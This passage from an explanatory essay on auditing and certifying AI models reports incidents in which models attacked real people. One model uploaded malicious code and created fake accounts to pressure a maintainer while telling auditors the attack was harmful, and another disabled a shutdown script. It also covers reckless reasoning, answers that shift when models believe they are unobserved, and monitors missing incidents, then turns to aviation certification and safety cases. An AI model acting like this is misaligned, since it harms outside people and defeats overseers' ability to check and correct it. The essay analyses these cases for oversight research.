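
- Researchers restarted the model partway through the incident, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but this made no meaningful difference to what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- They showed separate copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to read the evidence as coming from a real system.
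- They asked the model about possible harm. It admitted more when they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

None of these experiments involved looking inside the network. The researchers also analysed the model's activations, but they are much more cautious about those results. The analysis "weakly suggested" that, in some cases, the model's statements might have been inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state. For an unreleased research model involved in another incident, the internal evidence "weakly suggests" that the model rationalised evidence to continue its task. Anthropic's main conclusions, that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, do not depend on either finding. The internal evidence bears mainly on whether the models' statements were sincere, which is much harder to establish from behaviour.

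A model's own account sometimes passes this kind of test. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often, as expected if the assumption had driven its behaviour. The DeepMind team found something similar with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the researchers stated clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied.

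Auditors can therefore sometimes clear a model of a particular suspected wrongdoing, as long as the innocent explanation predicts what will happen when they change something. The innocent explanation of the PyPI attack failed because it predicted that Mythos 5 would back off as the evidence that the internet was real grew stronger, and the model mostly didn't.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, although they had found milder examples. In one, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical, then rationalised doing it in a simulated business. But Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Behaviour this common is easy to find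 once somebody tests the right situation, but repeating the existing tests any number of times would not have revealed it.

### The incident in the UK institute's test

A separate incident happened in July 2026, while UK AISI was testing Mythos 5's hacking ability. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

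In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute (2026) investigated whether the model attacked because it had mistaken the maintainer for a simulated character. They edited the summary the model had been working from just before the attack to include evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer.

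After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every observed run where it continued the task, even after 16 edits. When a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was also added, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An auditor who ran that last version only five times would have had about an even chance of seeing no attack.

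This is a serious problem for audits that rely on questioning a model, because its answers were correct but didn't predict its actions. The problem wasn't unique to Mythos 5, since six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Reading their reasoning would have helped only some of the time, because only 11% to 57% of the runs that led to an attack, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm.

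The researchers conclude only that the evidence "supports the hypothesis" that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, and that the gap between its answers and its actions "could indicate" that its alignment training worked less well on long, difficult tasks. They don't try to settle the second point because that would require details of how Anthropic trained the model.

These findings come from edited replays, direct questions and written reasoning, so they don't depend on an explanation of the network. Lindsey says the interpretability team has invested heavily in investigations like Anthropic's parallel assessment because they often hinge on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. That describes the question fairly, but the strongest published evidence about this incident is still behavioural.

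Internal evidence could be more useful for explaining why newer Claude models behaved better in the replays, where Opus 5.5 didn't attack at all. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two organisations' dispute over whether the improvement comes from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think that awareness may explain part of it, since Opus 5.5 wrote more often that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often. Suppressing test recognition, as Lindsey's team did with Sonnet 4.5, might help separate the two explanations, though with the same uncertainty about side effects.

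### What a clean report is worth

An auditor needs one confirmed example to report a fault, so a partial explanation only has to suggest where to look. A report that a model has no serious faults is a claim about every situation that could matter. If that claim is wrong, there may be no follow-up experiment to show it, as with a probe that finds nothing.

How much a clean report should reassure anyone depends on how often the same audit would miss a fault that was there. The few available figures come from very small numbers of cases:

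| Method | Known faults or incidents missed |
|---|---|
| Hidden-objective game, teams with weights and training data | 0 of 3 attempts |
| Hidden-objective game, team with prompts only | 1 of 1 attempt |
| Anthropic's offline monitors, on the incidents it studied in depth | 1 of 3 |
| Anthropic's wider search of its records | 0 of 4 |

The monitors in the third row read the models' written reasoning. They missed the PyPI attack because the model's biased reasoning led them to conclude, as the model had, that nothing was real.

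Even the perfect scores are compatible with high miss rates. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate could be as high as 63% after three successes in three attempts, and as high as 53% after four in four.

In the case in the last row, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which the first search had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity. This is some reassurance, but if the search detects only half of such incidents, finding four would suggest that about four more remain. The four known cases may also have been easier to find than others, since earlier work had already uncovered them.

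Repeating an audit helps if the new auditors can find what the previous ones missed. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault, and each audit independently misses such a fault a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. Four clean audits in a row would then reduce the chance of a fault to about 1 in 2,300. But if 5% of serious faults are of a kind that none of the auditors' methods can detect, the chance can't fall below about 1 in 180, however many clean audits there are.

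Nobody has measured that 5%, and planted faults can't reveal it, because people plant faults they already know how to create. The PyPI attack is evidence that it is above zero for a developer's usual tests. Anthropic tested several models before release, and every round lacked the same kind of exercise.

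## What a certifier would have to accept

Even a good audit leaves some doubt, and someone still has to decide whether the system may be used. Civil aviation regulators make the strictest familiar decisions of this kind, and decades ago they had to work out how to handle software that nobody could test thoroughly enough.

### One failure in a billion hours

The usual target for a critical system on an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is less excessive than it sounds, because a fleet flies so many hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that, across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that only just meets the target has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once. Each aircraft has many such systems.

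By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes about three billion test hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Running several copies at once shortens the test, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years on average before it failed. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies, and even 10,000 running together would take 114 years to produce one failure.

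They found an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. This doesn't help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs per second.

Language models are closer to the exception, because developers can run thousands of identical copies. Three billion test prompts would be expensive but not impossible. It would be harder to make those prompts resemble what people will send. Butler and Finelli also point out that testers have to judge whether each answer is right, and a grader that can't recognise some kind of harm will miss it in all three billion answers. One failure per billion uses is also a much weaker standard for a chatbot than one per billion hours is for an aircraft, since a chatbot that handled a billion messages a day would fail about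 once a day.

### Why other evidence doesn't close the gap

Developers fix the faults they find in testing, and one might hope to predict the final failure rate from how quickly it falls. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. Common bugs show up first, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it lowers the failure rate less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

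They also worked out what a perfect test record should do to the beliefs of someone who starts with no opinion. After T hours without a failure,

chance of no failure in the next t hours = T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%. Anyone confident about a period much longer than the test must have been fairly confident before the test started.

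An explanation of how a network works could be a good reason for that initial confidence, but somebody then has to justify trusting the explanation. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a similar argument about development methods. If a method has succeeded in all n previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). I think the same formula gives a reasonable first estimate for a method of explaining networks. If its explanations held up in ten cases out of ten, the next one would still have about an 8% chance of failing.

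Proofs avoid the need for a track record, but Littlewood and Strigini had two worries about them. A proof can contain a mistake, and it applies to a formal description of a product, not to the product in the real world. Software that checks every step of a proof has since mostly resolved the first worry. The second remains, as in the proof about a driverless car, which relies on a model of the street with no running children.

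Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of moderately good evidence produces only slightly better evidence. A good development record raises confidence a little before testing starts, and the tests raise it a little more, but together they still fall far short of showing a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

### How aviation certifies software anyway

DO-178, the main standard for airliner software, does not specify a required probability for software errors, because no available method could estimate one with enough confidence. The billion-hour target excludes software faults. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a later standard that, for the same reason, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data.

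Regulators instead control how developers build the software. Developers write down what it must do, derive a design from those requirements, and show which requirement each piece of code serves. They review and test the code against the requirements, with stricter rules where a failure would be more dangerous.

Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed. Even a developer who met the target would not know it until the product had been in service for a very long time. *Design for Validation* reports that Brian Perry, head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, conceded that the authority couldn't fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

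This compromise depends on the software having a design. A programmer wrote each line for a reason, which a reviewer can ask about. Nobody chose a neural network's weights individually, so its developer can document the training data, the training method and the tests, but not the purpose of each weight. A high-level explanation is the closest thing to the missing design document, but the developer writes it after training, and the reviewer has to check that it describes the network. A reviewer of ordinary software can compare the design with readable code, but checking a network's explanation requires measuring its faithfulness and bounding what it leaves unexplained, which are the parts that researchers find hardest.

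Another option is to rely less on the software. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, British nuclear industry guidelines didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it has to act. Any further protection had to come from separate systems. If a dangerous condition arises once a century and the software fails to respond one time in 10,000, the two coincide about once in a million years. The plant can therefore be very safe even if nobody has shown that the software is very reliable.

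### Europe's guidance on machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now adapting this system to neural networks. Its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI appeared on 10 November 2025 and builds on an earlier concept paper, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 covers systems that assist a person and Level 2 covers systems that work with one, so neither covers an AI that flies the aircraft alone. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that in September 2026 the agency was still moving towards those more specific requirements.

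The concept paper extends the aviation approach from code to data and training. Developers have to define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that the data represents them, and test how well the trained network generalises.

Explainability has a supporting role, and the paper separates two audiences for it. Developers and accident investigators need to find out why a system behaved as it did, while pilots and controllers need information they can understand and use in time. An explanation that suits a pilot could be too simple for an investigator, and neither kind of explanation replaces the rest of the evidence. If a network cannot be explained as fully as people would like, the guidance allows for other protection, such as monitoring the output and switching to a conventional backup.

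Formal methods can provide some of the evidence, such as showing that small changes to an input don't change the output much. Verifiers can already check such properties for small networks, and many proposed aviation networks are small. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops AI for aircraft, covers unfamiliar inputs in its safety assessment chapter and explainability in a separate one. This division seems right, since an explanation that fits familiar inputs may not fit unfamiliar ones.

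### A short safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim and breaks it down into smaller claims that people can check. The invented example below relies partly on a high-level explanation.

A clinic wants a language model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. The main claim is that, over the next three months, the model will file at most 1 in 1,000 messages reporting chest pain as routine. The developer has found a feature that seems to detect reports of chest pain, and explains that the model files a message as urgent whenever this feature is active. The case then needs at least these claims:

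| Claim | Meaning in this example | Support available today |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The feature detects chest pain and causes the model to choose "urgent" | Fairly good, for messages like those tested |
| Coverage | This is also true of the messages patients will send | Partial, for changes that somebody thought to test |
| Bounded remainder | The rest of the model rarely overrides the feature | Sampling only; no useful proof for a language model |
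| Monitoring | Staff find out about departures in time to prevent harm | Partial; nobody knows the miss rate for new kinds of failure |
| Identity | The clinic is using the model that the developer tested | Technically possible, but outsiders usually can't check |

Suppose the developer tests 6,000 messages that report chest pain. The feature is active every time, and the model files every message as urgent. The feature then misses at most 1 in 2,000 such messages, and the rest of the model overrides it in at most 1 in 2,000, each with 95% confidence. Adding the two limits gives the required 1 in 1,000, but with only 90% confidence that both hold.

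But just counting the model's mistakes would give a limit of 1 in 2,000 at 95% confidence, so using the explanation weakens the numerical claim.

It is more useful for the claims about coverage and monitoring. The developer can use it to choose which messages to try next, such as "it feels like someone is sitting on me", which describes chest pain without naming it, or a message that adds "but it's probably just heartburn". If the feature responds to the same complaint in Welsh, the developer has some reason to expect the model to file it correctly, but should still test this.

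The explanation also makes a simple monitor possible. Software can send a message to a nurse whenever the feature is active but the model chooses "routine". The clinic doesn't need a bound on how often the rest of the model overrides the feature, because the monitor catches every override, even one caused by a mechanism nobody has found. However, the monitor can't catch a message that fails to activate the feature, so the case for certification still depends on the feature activating on chest pain however patients describe it.

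A certifier also has to allow for the chance that one of the claims is false. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to do this, which is to assume that the system fails whenever an assumption doesn't hold. If the certifier thinks there is a 2% chance that the coverage claim is false, the expected failure rate is just over 2%, however good the test results are. That is probably too pessimistic, since the model would presumably still get many messages right. But even if it misfiled only a tenth of the relevant messages when the claim was false, the expected rate would be about 2.5 in 1,000, more than the clinic wanted to allow. Testing more messages from the same source would hardly change that rate.

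The last claim in the table, that the model in use is the one described in its safety documents, is easy to forget. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, points out that outsiders have no way to confirm it. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) proposes that developers publish a digital fingerprint of each model, record its safety tests inside secure hardware, and deposit a copy of the model for later release, so that people could eventually check both the fingerprint and the tests. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. This may be the easiest of the five claims to support well, and supporting it doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

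### What European rules require

None of the main current rules or company commitments treats an explanation as proof that a model is safe, although several ask for explanations.

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The assessment checks that a system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider may carry out the assessment itself. A system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role. These requirements help people use a system properly and challenge its decisions, but they don't require anyone to show how closely an explanation matches the network's computation.

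The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Some other changes took effect on 2 December 2026, according to THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026). For aviation, EASA instead puts the Act's high-risk requirements into its own rules.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had obligations under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those who follow it commit to evaluating serious risks from their most capable models, reducing those risks, and justifying a decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. The code's examples of ways to reduce risk include techniques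 that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, but developers don't have to use them.

Much of the code concerns the developer's organisation rather than the model. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, examines the commitment on who manages risk. A developer has to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible also need enough money, staff, information and computing power. The report compares these measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. As in aviation, control over the process partly makes up for a measurement that nobody can make. But aviation regulators can also inspect a design, and a neural network has much less design to inspect.

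### What developers have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to asking for a safety case. It recommends that developers of dangerous models make a "strong argument" that the models won't contribute to a catastrophe. For AI that can automate research, it says the argument must also address whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it can't commit to following them alone. Its plans include regular alignment assessments that make meaningful use of mechanistic interpretability, and outside review of its risk reports.

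In May 2026, Anthropic's safety roadmap gave 1 October as the target date for alignment assessments that would include findings from interpretability research. The company also planned to check its methods on models that it had deliberately misaligned. On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal in its current form. It reported that all its recent system cards include interpretability evidence, but that it had tested its safety arguments on misaligned models less than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against its principles for Claude, because these checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It is now reconsidering which alignment goals would be most effective.

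GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the roadmap's goals as non-binding, so retiring one doesn't break a firm commitment. For a certifier, it matters more that the goal never set a standard for the explanations. A developer could include interpretability findings in every assessment without knowing how much of the model they cover or how often they are wrong. A commitment to state, even roughly, how much of the model is unexplained would be more useful than a promise to include the findings.

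Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. Amodei's earlier plan was for embedded evaluators to have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has started working with some embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already recommended that every leading developer hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. The company plans to publish a proposal on the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026.

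Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well people can see what it is doing inside, but none of the five principles is a standard for explanations. Outside evaluators could still strengthen a safety case a lot by checking that the tested model is the one in use, choosing tests the developer hadn't considered, and looking for cases where the developer's explanation fails. But they would have the same tools as the developer, and even full access wouldn't let them produce a proof, because nobody knows how to write one.

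### Certificates with conditions

A certifier who can't get a strong guarantee about everything can still accept a narrower one. Restricting the task is the most effective way to narrow it, because this can remove the coverage problem. If the clinic replaced free-text messages with a form of 12 questions, each with three possible answers, there would be only 531,441 possible completed forms. A computer could run the model on all of them, and a clinician could check the rules for which ones are urgent. This would give a guarantee for every possible form without any explanation of the network. But patients could no longer describe a problem that the form doesn't mention, and the clinic would have little need for a language model.

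A certificate can also cover a limited period. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 19 months without a failure give a 95% chance of no failure in the next month. The certifier could then renew the certificate each month as the record grew. However, the certifier should measure the record by use rather than time, because if the number of messages rises tenfold next month, the chance of no failure falls to 19/29, or 66%. A new version of the model should start a new record, unless somebody can show that the change doesn't matter. A failure-free record also doesn't protect against an attacker who has been waiting for a valuable target.

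The third option is a certificate that lapses when a monitor finds too many departures from the explanation. One departure shouldn't be enough, because the nurse can deal with that message. Suppose the monitor normally sends the nurse two messages a week, and the certificate lapses if it sends ten or more in one week. If departures occur independently at the usual rate, this would happen by chance about once in 400 years, so a lapse would be good evidence that something had changed. Patients might have started using the service differently, or the developer might have altered the model without telling anyone.

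This works for harms that are small, frequent and correctable. It wouldn't have helped much with the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI, because a single action did the damage. For an agent with that kind of access, a monitor has to block the action before it happens, because a certificate that lapses afterwards doesn't help the people affected.

Adding a second check greatly reduces the rate of uncaught errors only if the two systems fail independently. Suppose the model misfiles 1 in 1,000 messages and the second system misses 1 in 100 errors. If their failures are independent, 1 in 100,000 messages will be misfiled without being caught. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this estimate is usually too optimistic because some inputs are harder than others. A failure by one system suggests that the input is difficult, which makes a failure by the other more likely. If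 the second system misses half of the messages that the model misfiles, the rate is 1 in 2,000.

The clinic's monitor has this problem in an extreme form. It uses the same feature as the explanation, so both miss a patient whose words don't activate that feature. A nurse who reads a random sample of the routine messages would be slower, but wouldn't depend on the feature.
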